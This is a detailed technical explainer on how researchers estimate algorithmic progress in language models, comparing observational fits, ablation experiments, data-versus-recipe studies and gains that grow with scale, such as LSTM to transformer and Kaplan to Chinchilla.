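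Errors in the compute data distort this estimate more than they would a fitted equation. If an entry in the database is far too low, the model will probably appear to need the least compute at its level and so end up on the line, while a later model whose entry is far too high will drop out. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year because of incorrect entries for a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. The line would also have been less steep if the data had included OpenAI's o1, which would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute, but there was no good estimate for it. At the low end, GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models must have passed some of them earlier.

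### Using model families to find the value of compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the two approaches. Ho and colleagues first gave each model a single capability score C, based on its results across many benchmarks, and then related this score to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k is the amount of capability that comes with more compute when the recipe and data stay the same, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed C changes from F₁ to F₂, where

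k log F₁ + b = k log F₂ + b + Δb

so log(F₁/F₂) = Δb/k, and the gain is F₁/F₂ = exp(Δb/k).

To find k, they needed models that differ in compute but were otherwise built and trained the same way. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Using that value, they calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. The gain is exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77), or about 6 times a year.

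The result changes a great deal with the choice of family:

| Family used for k | k | Δb per year | Gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

(The rounded figures in the last row would give 28, but Ho and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.) A smaller k raises the estimate because k is the divisor in Δb/k. It also makes Δb larger, because if compute contributed less to the rise in capability, algorithms must have contributed more. The researchers were suspicious of LLaMA 3.1's low slope and could not explain it, but they found no good reason to leave it out.

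So the central figure of 6 depends on how one company's models responded to scale. Scher objected that the paper put its line-on-a-graph estimate, with a median of about 10 times a year, in an appendix even though that estimate used more models than the 12 used to estimate k. He is right that 12 models from a single company are a weak basis for a general value of k, but more models do not help much if each line has only a few points.

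### Differences between developers

Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation has the same quality of algorithms for everyone in a given year. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped this assumption. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

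log-odds of score = constant + β log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score y between 0 and 1 are ln(y/(1 − y)). They make the relationship with compute closer to a straight line, since scores flatten out near the top and bottom of a test. An effect δ in this equation is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). The fitted β is 0.789 and the effect of the last period is 0.692, so the shared gain is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5-fold. This compares models from July 2024 to March 2025 with models from October 2022 to September 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is around 3.5-fold a year.

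However, a steady rate does not fit the results well. The effect of the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, slightly larger than the last period's. In the regression, the whole shared gain therefore came between the first two periods. When Mertens and colleagues restricted the data to ten major developers, the last period's effect was equivalent to only about a 2.2-fold gain, and they could not distinguish it from zero.

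*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among the highest scores. It used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a boundary, the highest score developers could expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, the boundary fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with an error below 2% in the share of models it covered. On mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept rising. If the compute needed to reach a given score had been falling by a factor of 16 every year on all kinds of task, the boundaries on those four tasks should have risen too.

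Differences between developers were much larger than the shared gain. Mertens and colleagues compared each company with a group of small developers. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that group, Microsoft about 60 times and Nvidia about 61 times. The often-quoted 61-fold spread is therefore the gap between Nvidia and the small developers. Among the ten named companies, the spread is about 27-fold. Some of the developer effect may come from distillation, because it includes access to teacher models as well as good datasets. Models from the same developer also varied. After adjusting for compute and period, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

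This variation helps explain why lines through the models that used the least compute are so steep. In the same dataset, the lowest compute of any model scoring 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included the small ones. The average shared gain over the whole period was 7.5-fold. When an unusually efficient developer first releases a small model, the line drops sharply, even if nobody's methods improved that month.

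### Guesses in the compute data

Many of the 809 models are not independent of one another. Most are on a public leaderboard of open models, where 770 entries are versions of 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues dated entries by when they were uploaded, and used the base model's token count when a version had none of its own. A 2024 adaptation of a 2023 model can therefore count as a 2024 model with the 2023 model's compute, and any improvement from the adaptation becomes part of the period effect.

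For 16 models, mostly proprietary, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates of training compute from the website LifeArchitect.ai. One was GPT-4.5, the best model in the data, estimated at 10^27.6 FLOP. That is 40 times 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that the largest training runs have now likely exceeded, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Their finding that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold depends on this estimate. When they repeated the analysis without the 16 models, scaling was still the main explanation for progress at the frontier.

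The best remaining model was then DeepSeek-V3, which the study lists at 10^25.8 FLOP. This appears to be far too high. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if N is the number of parameters used per token. Setting N to the total gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the study's figure. Counting all the parameters makes the model look about 18 times less efficient than it was, and may be one reason DeepSeek ranks so low among the major developers.

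Almost all estimates leave out post-training compute. Scher believed that post-training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, with Grok 4 an exception. Developers seldom publish the figure, so analysts cannot correct for it model by model.

### Why compute and date are hard to separate

More complete data would not remove a deeper difficulty. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and methods have improved over the same years. If capability depends on effective compute, then

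C = k(log F + gY)

where g is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress in logarithms and Y is the date. If every model used exactly as much compute as the trend for its date, log F would equal mY plus a constant, where m is the growth rate of compute. Capability would then rise by k(m + g) a year, and a high k with a low g would fit the data exactly as well as a low k with a high g.

In the Rosetta Stone data, capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. With m = ln 5, a k of 0.20 implies algorithmic progress of about 3 times a year, and a k of 0.12 implies about 20 times. These are close to the estimates from LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. A graph of frontier capability over time can't show which is right.

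Models with more compute also tend to be newer and to have better methods, so a simple line fitted through all of them counts some of the effect of better methods as an effect of compute. To avoid this, Ho and colleagues estimated k from model families. When they instead used all the models with known compute, k rose to 0.22 and the estimated gain at the frontier of capability fell to 2.7 times a year. They expected a bias in this direction.

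Analysts can also look for models far from the trend. In his survey, Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. From the relationship between compute and scores among OpenAI's models, he estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. But OpenAI could have used far more compute in 2025, and it may have chosen to train a small model because it had methods that made small models good.

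### When developers choose their compute

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens when the quality of a developer's algorithms influences how much it scales up. He does the algebra for the size of the dataset, but it is the same for compute. Let x be the logarithm of a model's compute and ε the amount by which its algorithms are better than the average for its date, also in units of log compute. Performance is then

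P = β(x + gY + ε)

plus a constant. The analyst has data on x and Y but not on ε.

Let compute grow by m a year along its trend, and let u be a model's distance above or below that trend, so that x = mY + u. Among models of the same date, the link between compute and algorithm quality is

ε = ρu + noise

A ρ of 0.3 means that a developer who uses ten times as much compute as its rivals also has algorithms about twice as efficient (10^0.3 ≈ 2). At −0.2, the developer with ten times the compute has algorithms only 63% as efficient. Since u = x − mY, performance becomes

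P = β[(1 + ρ)x + (g − ρm)Y + noise]

An analyst who fits performance to compute and date will therefore get a coefficient of β(1 + ρ) for compute and β(g − ρm) for date. The estimated rate of progress is the date coefficient divided by the compute coefficient:

estimated g = (g − ρm)/(1 + ρ)

This equals the true g only if ρ is zero. In an invented example, algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and compute grows by a factor of 4 a year, so g = ln 3 = 1.10 and m = ln 4 = 1.39. If ρ is 0.3, the estimate is (1.10 − 0.42)/1.3 = 0.53, or a factor of 1.7 a year. If ρ is −0.2, it is (1.10 + 0.28)/0.8 = 1.72, or a factor of 5.6 a year. Adding more models doesn't remove this error, because the formula gives the value that the estimate approaches as the number of models grows.

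Nobody knows the sign of ρ. Whitfill argues that it could be positive because the companies with the largest datasets also tend to have the best engineers. It could also be negative, because a company with better algorithms can release the leading model without scaling as far as its competitors. Some evidence supports each possibility. All the major developers in Mertens and colleagues' data were more efficient than the small ones, which suggests a positive link. Scher's critic described Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B as cases in which companies used compute to make up for weak algorithms, which would be a negative link. Mertens and colleagues' regression includes a separate effect for each developer, which removes the part of the problem caused by lasting differences between companies but not the part caused by differences between models within a company, which are also large.

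Whitfill simulated how much this could matter, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. With a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and algorithm quality led to an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 led to 93%. He cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much algorithm quality varies, which he had to assume.

He also suggests, very tentatively, that the 2024 study may overstate the logarithmic rate of progress by a factor of nine. The exponent β on data is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the study's fit. If only the exponent is wrong, the estimated rate falls from 3 times a year to about 1.13 times. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

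The factor of nine is probably too large. Selection would also bias the date coefficient, and by the formula above, it could make the exponent nine times too small only if ρ were about −0.89. The study's estimated rate for data was roughly 0.9 a year in logarithms. With that ρ, the true rate would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew far faster, so selection can't account for the whole gap unless methods for using data were getting worse. The exponents also measure slightly different things. The experiments subtracted an irreducible loss before calculating how fast the rest shrinks, whereas Ho and colleagues set it to zero, which makes the same improvement look like a smaller proportional fall. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted their main formula without an irreducible loss, and they got an exponent of only 0.05 for compute from their controlled training runs.

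The bias, whatever its size, is a problem for every observational estimate. Whitfill proposes looking for events that changed how much compute some developers used without affecting their algorithms, which would show the effect of compute alone. Otherwise, researchers have to train the models themselves and choose how much compute each algorithm gets.

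## Measuring gains by retraining: separating data from model design

Researchers who measure gains by training models themselves mostly use ablation. They take a modern recipe, replace one component with an older version, retrain the model and see how much worse it does. They can also keep the recipe and change the training data, which observational studies can rarely do. But dozens of training runs at the scale of a leading model would cost far too much, so the experiments below use a tiny fraction of that compute.

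### From a training curve to a gain

An ablation produces two training curves, one for each version of the recipe. To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, the researcher picks a loss that both versions reach, then divides the compute the older version needed by the compute the newer one needed. For example, if the modern recipe reaches that loss in 10¹⁵ FLOP and the version with the older component takes 1.5 × 10¹⁵, the newer component is worth a factor of 1.5. The researcher doesn't have to extrapolate a scaling law, because both versions reach the target loss.

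Gundlach and colleagues did this with a very small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They used a loss of 5.3 as the target, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Activation function: GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Encoding of word positions: sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalization: RMSNorm after each block to RMSNorm before it | 1.87 |
| Normalization before each block: LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
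| Optimizer: SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule: best of three against the others | under 1.05 |

No figure in the table reaches 2, and the figures are less settled than their two decimal places suggest. For rotary encoding, Gundlach and colleagues cite one earlier estimate of 1.1 to 1.3 and another of 1.7, and they expect the figure to depend on how much text the model reads at once.

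All of these numbers depend on how well researchers tune each recipe's settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment). A method with badly chosen settings can look much worse than it is. If researchers tune the new method carefully and run the old one on default settings, they will count the benefit of tuning as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues tried three learning rates for each version, and more when the usual one was not the best.

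Optimizers are hard to compare fairly. Researchers long believed that SGD, an older method than AdamW, was inherently bad at training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues used the study's recommended settings and still measured a 1.67-fold gain from AdamW, but they found it almost impossible to scale up SGD with batches of more than 128 sequences. The gain may come from AdamW itself or from people knowing better how to tune it.

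They had a similar problem with the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. The standard advice in 2017 was to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorize a small dataset. With plentiful web text, dropout made their test model worse, raising its loss from 5.9 to 6.5. Had they followed the advice, the transformer would have appeared to save even more compute. By leaving dropout out, they measured how well an LSTM can perform given what researchers know now. That is the right comparison for judging the architecture, but it probably makes 2017 practice look better than it was.

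Tuning has no natural stopping point. The field took years to find good settings for transformers, and nobody is likely to spend as much effort on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings for the older methods might exist and might shrink the gaps they measured. Since newer methods are usually tuned more, ablations will more often overstate a gain than understate it.

### Why separate gains do not multiply

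Multiplying the gains from separate changes can overstate their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a "Retro" transformer that reverted four components at once: the activation function, the position encoding, the normalization and the learning-rate schedule. The gains from the separate ablations multiply to 3.55, but the measured gain from all four together was 1.33. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM and measured a gain of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

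The second result is more striking but adds hardly any evidence, because 7.9 and 21.7 both include the same factor for the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, which cancels out when they are compared. In both results, the product of the separate estimates is too high by a factor of about 2.7. The size of this discrepancy is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs of different sizes. Reading the same comparison from individual training curves gives a gain of 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. The gain is smaller than the product by either method, but by a factor of somewhere between 1.3 and 2.7.

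Multiplying the gains measured by separate ablations can overstate the total. Suppose two changes together double efficiency, but neither has any effect alone. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each ablation gives a factor of 2, and multiplying them gives 4. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might well run worse than the original Model T. Multiplying can also understate the total. If two changes fix the same instability, removing either one has no effect as long as the other remains, so the ablations miss the gain.

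Papers that introduce a new technique usually add it to an existing recipe, so they have the same problem in reverse. Two papers may each report a 1.5-fold gain from solving the same problem, but a developer who adopts both will not get a 2.25-fold gain. The combined effect of a long list of published improvements is therefore largely unknown until somebody trains one model with all of them and another with none. Even Gundlach and colleagues multiply separate gains when they have no such experiment. They estimate total progress at small scale to be about 76-fold by multiplying their own figure of 7.9 by three figures from other people's work: 2 for using only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Going by their own result, the true total could easily be lower.

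### Why loss cannot rank datasets

Loss can be used to compare models in these ablations because every version trains on the same text. When the text differs, the comparison is unreliable because loss depends partly on how predictable the text is. Tidy educational prose is easier to predict than forum posts, so a model trained and tested on educational prose will have a lower loss without necessarily being more capable. Testing every model on the same text doesn't solve this, because the model with the lowest loss will tend to be the one whose training data most resembles that text.

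One example is nanochat, an open-source project in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and other contributors try to match GPT-2 in as little training time as possible. In March 2026 they switched to a different dataset. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the loss on held-out text then fell from 0.746 to 0.719 bits per byte, a large drop by the project's standards, but the developers warn that the two losses are not comparable. The model's benchmark score fell slightly, from 0.260 to 0.257, because the developers had also cut the training time.

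Comparing datasets therefore requires benchmarks, which are noisier. The nanochat developers ran that same training command seven times and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven runs missed the target, GPT-2's score of 0.2565. The developers also found that shuffling the order of the data files could change the score, even though the documents inside were already in random order.

### The argument that progress is mostly data

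Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He thinks few changes to architecture or training methods have mattered much in recent years, apart from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, examples written by paid experts, and synthetic data aimed at particular skills. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much weaker Llama 2. He also thinks a model of GPT-4's size would have been substantially worse if OpenAI had trained it on GPT-3's data, even if there had been enough of it.

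Spending on data is consistent with this account. Ho reports in a survey for Epoch AI that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. But this only shows that the companies value data. They may be buying abilities that no realistic amount of extra compute would have produced, in which case a compute-equivalent gain is the wrong measure of the benefit.

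Millidge says "better" data means data that resembles the tasks people care about, including the benchmarks. He guesses that Llama 2 would easily beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. On this view, some of the measured progress is specialization, and its size depends on how closely the test matches the skills developers chose to train.

Ho finds the argument largely persuasive but isn't sure it fits the measured rates, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. The well-known 2024 estimate of 3 times a year also complicates the argument, because it measured loss on fixed collections of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that better training data reduces that kind of loss only slightly but improves benchmark results a lot. If this is right, data could explain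 most of the progress on benchmarks but little of the 2024 estimate.

Data and algorithms are also hard to separate. One reader replied to Byrnes that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms, and that practice problems for reinforcement learning were useless before someone invented the training method. Another noted that an algorithm, not a person, had filtered one of the best-known educational datasets. In an experiment, the practical solution is to count whatever goes into the training files as data and everything else as the recipe.

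Comparing existing models can't separate the effects of data and model design, because developers change both at once. A commenter on Byrnes's post plotted three families of models and found that Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute that two families from 2023 needed to reach the same score on a common-sense benchmark. The commenter took this as a sign of DeepMind's better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books, which could also explain the result. Millidge proposed training an old and a new recipe on both an old and a new dataset, with the same compute each time. He said he would bet heavily that the datasets matter more.

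### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han published a very similar experiment in September 2026. Gundlach and colleagues, who tested no datasets themselves, cite it as a sign that newer datasets may matter more than older studies suggest. Patel and Han took one public recipe and one public corpus (body of training text) for each year from 2019 to 2025. The first recipe is GPT-2's. The last is from OLMo 2, an open model made by the research institute Ai2, and uses a newer optimizer, position encoding, normalization and activation function. The first corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers trained a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

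They trained combinations of these from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus, which is a fair use of loss. Every run had the same tokenizer, batch size and context length (the amount of text the model reads at once). For most recipes they tested learning rates at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to choose the rates for other combinations. For OLMo 2 they used Ai2's published settings for small models.

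They compared results across corpora using OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. For each point on their compute curves, they trained the model at least three times from different random seeds. They also ran all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but only once each.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus gave a 12.0-fold gain, and changing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Over six years, these average 1.51 times a year for data and 1.24 times a year for recipes. The results support Millidge's bet, at least at this scale.

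The joint result is more awkward. When Patel and Han went from the 2019 pair directly to the 2025 pair, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44. The shortfall, a factor of about 3, is close to the one that Gundlach and colleagues found between components of a recipe. It also means that the split between data and recipe depends on which change comes first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, the possibilities are:

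| Order of the changes | Credit to the corpus | Credit to the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus first | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Recipe first | 4.1 | 3.7 |

On a log scale, data accounts for 92% of the combined gain when the two changes are counted in one order and 52% in the other. The Shapley value averages these, giving 72%. Data contributes more than model design in both orders, but the often-quoted comparison of 12.0 with 3.7 doesn't show how much the two gains overlap.

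Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the corpus explains 88% of the variation in OLMES scores across the grid. But those effects are measured in test points, while the gains are factors of compute. Effects that add in points need not multiply in compute unless the curves of score against compute are parallel. The remaining 12% of the variation includes both interactions and noise from single runs, so there could also be some real overlap between the gains.

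### How far the result carries

The largest budget in this experiment was 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/300,000 of the training compute that the 6ND rule gives for DeepSeek-V3. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less as models grow, because a small model has little capacity and benefits from having junk removed, while a large one can absorb nearly everything and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a huge compute budget has to repeat it many times, which works worse than using a bigger corpus of lower average quality. An earlier study of datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, points the same way, though not decisively. At 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most of the older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, but the study claimed a factor of 10 for its own new corpus.

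Recipes may well matter more at large scale, an effect the experiment could not capture. Much of the work on model design has gone into making large training runs possible, by preventing numerical instability, saving memory or keeping thousands of chips busy. The 2019 recipe mostly runs without such help at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of these inventions. With today's largest budgets, that recipe might fail to train a model, and the compute-equivalent gain would then have no definite value. The experiment also doesn't measure gains from designs that make a model cheaper to use, or from better tokenizers, since every run used GPT-2's tokenizer.

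The choice of benchmark also affected the ranking of corpora. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English, and the Pile's specialized text probably helps little with them. On a coding test the order might have been reversed. The recipe of the open model GPT-NeoX scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it did better at smaller ones and had a lower loss. This drop may just be noise in OLMES.

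Patel and Han also warn that their error bars for recipes are too narrow, because the learning rate was the only setting they tuned carefully. This favored OLMo 2, whose developers had already found good settings for models of this size. If someone had done the same for the 2019 recipe, the factor of 3.7 might be smaller.

Their joint rate of 1.57 a year is about half the 2024 estimate of 3. They attribute the difference to their small scale, the recipes and corpora they chose, and the use of a benchmark instead of loss. Most of their corpora are also different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Better selection from a fixed archive must eventually stop producing gains, but the experiment included none of the expert-written and synthetic data that Millidge emphasizes.

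### Dividing up a 600-fold fall in cost

Without a retraining experiment to separate them, estimates of how much progress came from data and how much from algorithms are far less certain. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* reports that in January 2026 his nanochat beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks, for $73. The original cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Karpathy credited better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but did not say how much each contributed.

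Byrnes suggested how the 600 might break down:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 from optimizations, such as making fuller use of each chip
- 8 from better data

He chose these factors so that they would multiply to exactly 600. Only the first has an outside source, an estimate by Epoch AI that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. He offered the split as a plausibility check and said that he was no expert and had not looked into the details. Comments on the first version of his post had already led him to raise his estimate of all other learning-algorithm gains since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, from 3–5x to about 10x.

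Other splits fit just as well. With the same factor of 6 for hardware, multiplying Patel and Han's separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 leaves a factor of 2.3 for optimizations, while using their joint gain of 15 leaves 6.7. Neither calculation is quite right for nanochat, which used a different recipe, corpus and test. The two results differ only because the first multiplies gains that overlap.

Counting FLOP gives a partial check on Byrnes's estimates. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and if its training text was about the size of OpenWebText, one pass through it took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The nanochat notes give 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the whole January run. Different sources report 12, 20 or 100 passes for GPT-2, which would mean that training compute fell about 22-fold, 37-fold or 190-fold. Byrnes's factors for learning algorithms and data, which together should account for this fall, multiply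 to 40, which agrees well with 20 passes. With 100 passes, a factor of only about 3 would remain for hardware and optimizations combined, half of what he assigned to hardware alone. Even an exact FLOP count would not show how much of the fall came from the data and how much from the recipe.

Another check holds the hardware constant. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 took 24 hours on a machine with eight H100 chips, according to 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The January 2026 run took 3.04 hours on the same kind of machine, so training time fell about eightfold in under two years without newer chips. Some of the drop may come from a difference in aims, since in 2024 he was trying to reproduce the model, not to pass a particular score as fast as possible.

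Later work on the project shows the effect of data directly in one case. Karpathy had tried replacing his educational dataset with several others, and each had made the results worse. Then a contributor found ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and the record fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, though the model's size and the number of tokens per parameter also changed. Five days later, nanochat reached 1.80 hours through changes that an AI system had found by experimenting on a smaller model. At the January price of $24 an hour, that run would cost $43, so the fall in cost that Byrnes was trying to explain had grown from 600-fold to 1,000-fold in six weeks.

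Somebody could measure the data factor directly by training the January recipe on OpenWebText until it matched GPT-2 and comparing the compute. If Byrnes's factor of 8 is right, the run would take about a day and cost just under $600.

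## When an improvement is worth more at larger scale

The retraining experiments used far less compute than it takes to train a leading model. This doesn't matter if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because a twofold gain in a small run would then be twofold in a large one too. If the saving grows with scale, small experiments understate it and no single multiplier can describe it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore write the gain as a function, f(C). If the older method, called the reference algorithm, needs compute C to reach some loss, the newer method needs C/f(C) to reach the same loss.

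### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose that under both methods the reducible loss (the loss minus its irreducible part, E) falls as a power of compute:

old method: L − E = aC^(−α)

new method: L − E = bC^(−β)

To match the old method's loss at compute C, the new method needs an amount C′ for which b(C′)^(−β) = aC^(−α). Solving this gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β), and dividing C by C′ gives

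f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. On a logarithmic graph of reducible loss against compute, the two methods form parallel lines. If β is larger than α, the lines move apart as compute rises. For example, with invented exponents of 0.08 for the old method and 0.10 for the new one, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies it by about 4. A gain of 5 at 10¹⁶ FLOP would be about 20 at 10¹⁹ and 80 at 10²².

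That calculation uses the old method's compute. If the new method's compute rises a thousandfold instead, the gain grows by a factor of 1000^(β/α − 1), or about 5.6, because the old method needs more than a thousand times as much compute to match it. The published totals below refer to the newer method's compute, so they are larger than f(C) would be at the same number of FLOP.

A gain can also shrink with scale. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

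### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. A transformer computes directly with all the earlier tokens in its window. To find out whether the transformer's advantage depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on C4, a public collection of web text. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter. They searched for the best learning rate at four or more sizes of each model type and used a fitted power law to choose the rate for the other sizes.

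They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, taken from a separate fit, and fitted a power law to the lowest losses each type of network reached at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The transformer's line was steeper. In the first version of the paper, the gain was 6.28 at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 at a loss of 4.4. Ho puts the second comparison at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the gain roughly quadrupled as compute rose 30-fold.

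The other changes hardly affected the slope. The modern transformer and the "Retro" version, which reverts four of its components, gave nearly parallel lines, as did SGD and AdamW. Of the changes tested, only the switch of architecture was clearly worth more at larger scale. Such an improvement is hard to recognize early, because a researcher limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen a sixfold gain, while a large developer might eventually get a gain of several hundredfold.

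### Correcting the split between parameters and data

The second scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's advice on dividing a compute budget to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on this. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula for loss as the truth and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule, under which the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. Putting four budgets into their formulas gives:

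| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's split | Best split under the formula | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.7 million parameters, 970 million tokens | 10 million parameters, 170 million tokens | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million parameters, 6.2 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7.3 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 5.8 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7 |
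| 10²³ | 220 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 15 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 7.3 |

As compute increases, the gain falls until the two rules nearly agree, at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and then rises, eventually about as fast as the square root of compute, so no single power of compute describes it. The mistake made little difference until training runs became large, which helps explain why it lasted until 2022. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's team went wrong by using small models, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and keeping the warm-up period at the start of training the same length for every run.

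The exact gains depend on one fitted formula being right. At 10²³ FLOP, the formula's best split of compute between parameters and tokens is about 78 tokens per parameter, while the usual Chinchilla ratio is about 20.

### Which total belongs to which version

In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 amounted to a factor of about 3,360 for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They multiply 352 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 for correcting that rule, and about 2.6 for other changes, whose gains they treat as the same at every scale. Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain (ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360).

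Older accounts give much larger totals, partly because they use the first version of the paper and partly because some refer to a later year and more compute.

| Version | Training compute | LSTM to Kaplan transformer | Kaplan to Chinchilla | Total gain | Share from these two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (2023) | 352 | 3.7 | 3,360 | 88% |
| November 2025 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (2023) | 725 | 3.7 | 6,930 | 89% |
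| November 2025 | about 10²³ FLOP (2025) | 846 | nearly 10 | 21,400 | 91% |

The Epoch AI survey's "over 20,000×" is the figure in the last row of the table. The survey also quotes a rate of 2.23× a year, which corresponds to the 6,930× in the row above. The 2026 ICML abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives 6,930×. The revised total is about 2.1× a year over the same 11 years.

The years in the table are a little misleading. They come from a trend line through Epoch AI's list of notable models, and the largest training runs used much more compute than the line gives. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 33 times the line's value of 10²³ FLOP for 2024 and 2025.

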